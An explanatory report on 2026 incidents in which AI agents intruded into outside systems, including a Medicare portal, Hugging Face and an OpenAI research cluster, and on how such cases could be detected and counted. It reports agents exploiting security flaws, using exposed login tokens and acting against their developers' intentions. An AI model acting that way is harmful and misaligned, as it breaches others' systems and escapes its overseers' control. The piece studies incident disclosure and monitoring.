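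OpenAI sent its notice at 2.42 am on 10 September to an address where the public can report security problems. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, checked the inbox once a day and saw the email on the afternoon of 11 September. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, informed the country's cyber intelligence agency and took the portal offline that evening. The portal had stayed online with the flaw for 88 days after the intrusion, 34 of them after OpenAI documented the incident.

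The news did not reach the prime minister's office or Australia's AI Safety Institute until 19 September, nine days after the email. That day, a minister's aide asked whether the agency had involved the institute, and the agency's head of cybersecurity replied that it had not. Staff had rated the incident "low" in impact, which may explain why they treated it as a routine security problem.

Government staff also worried about who would announce the Medicare breach first. On 18 September they discussed a news report that OpenAI had disclosed six incidents in other countries. OpenAI planned to publish cases "ready for disclosure" within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve, but the company would decide when a case was ready. For a few days the government also wanted to control when the public found out about the breach. The head of cybersecurity planned to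 ask OpenAI not to publish anything about it without mutual agreement.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the investigation would also examine why government systems had not detected it.

OpenAI told the agency by email that its review had found no evidence of access to patient records. A briefing for the minister on 18 September contained much the same statement, while staff were still checking their own logs. The claim is still believable, because the portal did not contain individual patients' records. The agent did see aggregate statistics and the names of internal files that were not public.

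### What outsiders could have detected

Radiation monitoring offers a useful comparison, but the two detailed cases do not divide neatly into a visible plume and a hidden river.

| AI incident | Evidence outside the developer | Closest radiation case |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | The victim's alerts and a log of over 17,000 actions | A plume that crosses a border |
| Medicare portal | Any traces in government server logs, which nobody had examined | Air-monitor tapes near Fukushima, measured for caesium only later |
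| Message board of May and June; takeover of OpenAI's research cluster, 13–19 July | Almost none | A river inside a closed zone |

The Hugging Face breach resembles the fallout that reached Sweden in 1986 and the ruthenium cloud of 2017. In each case, the people affected could detect the event without help and describe it in some detail. Wind records and the age of the fuel pointed the ruthenium researchers to the Southern Urals within weeks, but Hugging Face could tell only that the intruder was an AI agent, probably built for security research. A computer intrusion can pass through several unrelated services, and investigators can't use physical laws to trace it from the last service back to the first.

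The Medicare intrusion happened on a computer that the Australian government controlled, so its officials were in a much better position than the villagers on the Techa. They could have detected the intrusion if they had monitored for the right activity. Once OpenAI told them where to look, they confirmed the flaw within five days. Better monitoring by potential victims could reveal more such cases without new disclosure by developers. Monitoring would be less useful when an agent's requests look like ordinary traffic.

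The events inside OpenAI most resembled the Techa River contamination. Outsiders could not have detected most of the agents' messages, the internal alert in June or the decision to let the test continue. Those details became public because OpenAI published them.

One event falls between these categories. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated OpenAI research task created a repository on Hugging Face using login tokens that people had accidentally exposed online. OpenAI reported this three months later in its technical report and found no evidence linking it to the July breach. The activity left traces on Hugging Face's platform, but thousands of legitimate users create repositories there every day.

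### Delays and uncounted cases

These delays lasted weeks or months, whereas the Soviet government took almost 32 years to admit the Kyshtym explosion. OpenAI and Anthropic also reported some intrusions that outsiders had apparently not traced to them. These disclosures make it hard to argue that AI companies generally concealed incidents in 2026, but they do not show how many other cases exist.

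The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more cases of agents clearly violating their developers' or users' intentions, across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such cases systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Most of the documented cases may not have been intrusions into other organizations, so they cannot simply be added to the table of breaches.

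Random checks of developers' records would be a poor way to find the missing intrusions. Suppose that one agent run in 100 million ends in an intrusion, a rate invented for this example:

- in 2 billion runs, the expected number of intrusions is 2,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 20
- in a random sample of 1 million runs, it is 1,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 0.01

An inspector who read a million transcripts would have about a 1 per cent chance of seeing any of the twenty. A targeted search is far more efficient, but the searcher has to know what to look for. OpenAI improved its search using what it learned from the Hugging Face incident, so it may still miss intrusions of a different kind.

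With enough known cases, researchers could estimate how many were still unknown by comparing two lists. If developers had found 20 intrusions and victims had found 10, with 5 on both lists, developers would have found half of the victims' cases. If developers had also found half of all cases, the total would be about 40. The two lists would contain 25 different cases, so about 15 would be missing from both.

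This method works only if being on one list does not make a case more likely to be on the other. Large, noisy attacks are easier for everyone to find, which would make the estimate too low. The victims' list for 2026 is also far too short. Of the breaches whose first discoverer is known here, only Hugging Face's was found by the victim.
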